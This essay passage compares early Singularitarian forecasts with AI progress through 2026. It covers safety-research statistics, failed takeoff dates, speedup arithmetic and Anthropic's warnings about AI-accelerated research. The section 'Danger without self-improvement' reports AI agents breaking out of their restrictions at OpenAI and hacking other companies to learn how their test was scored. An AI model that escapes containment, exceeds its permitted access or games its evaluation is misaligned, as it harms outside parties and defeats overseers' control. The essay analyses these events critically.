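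In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Silva and Serena Oduro built on Gebru and Torres's argument and tried to measure its consequences. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research grew from 0.5% of papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics research. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

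The method accounts for some of this. The classifier had to put each paper in exactly one category, and the definition of ethics included research on discrimination. A paper mainly about racial discrimination would have counted as ethics even if its author had called it safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledged this and called the definitions their main design decision.

Their figures also show that research on race is rare throughout the field. They found 254 papers that focused on race, and 55% of these appeared at three ethics conferences. The other seven conferences had about 114 among 67,582 papers, or about one in 590. At that rate, the 2,182 safety papers would include about four on race, but they included none. That is a little worse than machine-learning research in general, but it hardly proves a special inheritance from eugenics.

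Silva and Oduro's evidence about companies does not depend on the classifier. AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangers that would make them add safeguards or stop. These concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control. Most have no threshold for a system that treats Black people worse, for example in housing or criminal justice, though Silva and Oduro named Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. The frameworks support their claim that companies have adopted a narrow idea of safety, whatever its origins.

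### The dates

The Singularitarians' earliest forecasts failed. Worley reported that the most optimistic members expected a hard takeoff between 2005 and 2010. At first, Yudkowsky guessed that a seed AI would arrive in 2020, though he had hoped to finish one by 2010. By the end of 2026 no machine far exceeded the best human minds in almost every field, though some did so in particular fields.

The latest predicted date, about 2030, has not yet passed. The range probably came from Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. If it has not happened by 2031, most of Worley's Singularitarians will have been wrong about the date.

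The years without a Singularity count against such forecasts. Suppose that in 2001 a Singularitarian put the chance of a Singularity between 2005 and 2030 at 80%, spread evenly over those years, and the chance of a later date or never at 20%. By the end of 2026, 22 of the 26 years have passed without one. She had given the remaining four years about 12% in total, compared with 20% for later or never, so her chance of a Singularity by 2030 should have fallen from 80% to about 38%. This calculation leaves out how much AI had improved, which would push the figure back up.

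Worley also had a fallback date. He thought that by 2040 at the latest, computers should be fast enough to try vast numbers of programs until one turned out to be a Friendly AI that could bring about the Singularity. This was a last resort in case humans were not clever enough to write the program themselves. AI development has since combined elements of both methods. Engineers design a system and its training by hand, and an automatic search then finds the numbers that make it work. The search finds capable systems, but it cannot select a friendly one unless somebody knows how to recognise it.

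The Singularity Institute's December 2012 newsletter announced a study of AI forecasts, but the Institute later added a warning that the findings came from an error in the dataset. The study, by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Many seemed to put its arrival 15 to 25 years away, whether people made them in the 1950s or the 2000s. People often repeat this pattern as a joke about AI.

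### Nanotechnology as the deadline

The nanotechnology war that Yudkowsky was racing to beat never happened. Worley expected nanotechnology to help AI advance, and he ruled out an immediate hard takeoff because nanotechnology was not advanced enough. AI has since made most of its progress on ordinary silicon chips, so it did not need molecular machines to get this far.

AI has come before nanotechnology, as Bostrom wanted, although nobody planned it that way. His argument for this order assumed that people would build superintelligence "with great care", so it is much less reassuring if they are racing one another.

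Without the nanotechnology deadline, the main reason left to hurry is that people die in the meantime. Yudkowsky used to make this argument himself. He is now willing to wait despite those deaths because he thinks that if companies built a superintelligence, it would kill everyone.

Yudkowsky once wanted to finish building AI before somebody built nanoweapons. An AI company can now argue similarly that it has to finish before a less careful company or a hostile country does. This argument is better because such rivals exist, but it tempts people to skip precautions in the same way.

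### A small group of programmers

The Singularitarians thought a small, dedicated team could write the first seed AI. Worley hoped his FAQ would reach someone who would "go on to help code the Seed AI rather than die a starving artist". He thought the right software mattered more than computing power.

Far more money went to AI companies than to the Singularity Institute, which was spending about $500,000 a year in 2011. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public.

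OpenAI comes closest to what Worley had in mind, because it began in 2015 as a nonprofit that wanted AI to benefit everyone. But it started with promises of $1 billion, and within four years it had set up a profit-making arm to pay for computers, apparently because it could not afford to continue the work as a nonprofit.

Still, the Singularitarians influenced the people who did build AI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the DeepMind founders who spoke at the 2010 Summit, got early money from Peter Thiel. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that in his opinion Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up general AI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in it, helped DeepMind get funded, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing him, but the claim is plausible, because a small group that tells talented people AI will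 be the most important invention in history is likely to lead some of them to build it.

### Danger without self-improvement

Yudkowsky's original case depended heavily on an AI that redesigns itself. According to AISafety.info, he now thinks ordinary improvements by human engineers might make an AI powerful enough to be dangerous before it starts improving itself.

The events of 2026 fit this later view. Yudkowsky and colleagues recalled that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) began breaking out of their restrictions at OpenAI in May and hacking other companies in July. One target was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a group that tests AI systems, investigated that attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test they were taking.

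The incident closely resembles Omohundro's example of a chess robot that breaks into other computers to play better chess. The agents had a harmless assignment, and breaking in helped them do it well. The incident supports Omohundro's claim about goals but not the claim about an intelligence explosion, because people at OpenAI had trained the agents.

It also counts against the idea that humanity would get no warning. OpenAI contained the agents, outsiders studied what had gone wrong, and people had the chance to learn from it, as Goertzel had expected they would from early AIs. Yudkowsky could correctly answer that this lesson came from agents that were still weak enough to catch, but in 2008 he had thought that AI might go from weak to unstoppable too quickly for many such lessons.

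### How much of AI research does AI do?

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the estimate is not independent. Also in September, Anthropic concluded in the safety report published with its new model, Claude Opus 5.5, that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

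These two findings are compatible, by the same arithmetic that limited Engelbart's tools. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly, the whole job would go only about 35% faster (1/0.74). Larger shares give these results:

| Share of the work that takes no time | Speed of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Most of the acceleration comes when automation is nearly complete. Automating half the work only doubles the pace, but going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. So the fact that the pace did not double in 2026 is good evidence that an explosion had not started, but weak evidence about whether one will.

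This calculation is crude. Supervising Claude takes people time, which lowers the real gain, but Claude may also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, which raises it. Doing a given share of the work also doesn't necessarily cut the delay by the same share. If researchers spend much of their time waiting for a training run to finish, an AI that does everything else instantly cannot shorten that wait. Anthropic's enormous spending on computing suggests that chips are a serious limit.

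More than twenty researchers, including Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, discussed the subject in a paper that September. They wrote that, according to some tentative extrapolations, AI would be carrying out months-long research projects by mid-2028. In 2008, the people who took self-improving AI seriously were mostly outsiders.

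Anthropic soon became less relaxed, and in early November it amended its prospectus to warn that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz (2026) called this passage highly scary in *AI #193*. None of Anthropic's existing models had crossed the threshold, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. The company also admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately and might not notice the next one in time.

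A prospectus is an unreliable source of forecasts because companies list everything that might go wrong so that investors cannot sue them later for keeping quiet. This warning also makes the product sound powerful. The admission about noticing too late is more informative because it does not make the company look good. Anthropic has far better information about its own research than any outsider, yet it has no measurements like Fermi's to warn it in advance.

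Progress so far has looked more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. It took many years and happened in public, and several companies stayed close together by hiring one another's staff and copying one another's ideas. No project went from weak and unnoticed to all-powerful in a few weeks. Hanson was less accurate about the cause, since he thought uploads were the most likely source of the next great jump in growth, and nobody has made one. Yudkowsky's picture also allows for long, steady progress before a sudden change, so the record so far does not refute him, but it gives no particular support to his claim that a sharp jump was the most likely outcome.

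Anthropic now wants to build an AI that helps to build better AI, as the Singularity Institute once wanted to do. Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that this is the core of its business plan, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Yet UA.News reports that Anthropic does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. In 2002, Yudkowsky stopped preparing to write code because he had not solved that problem, but Anthropic is continuing with people supervising the work.
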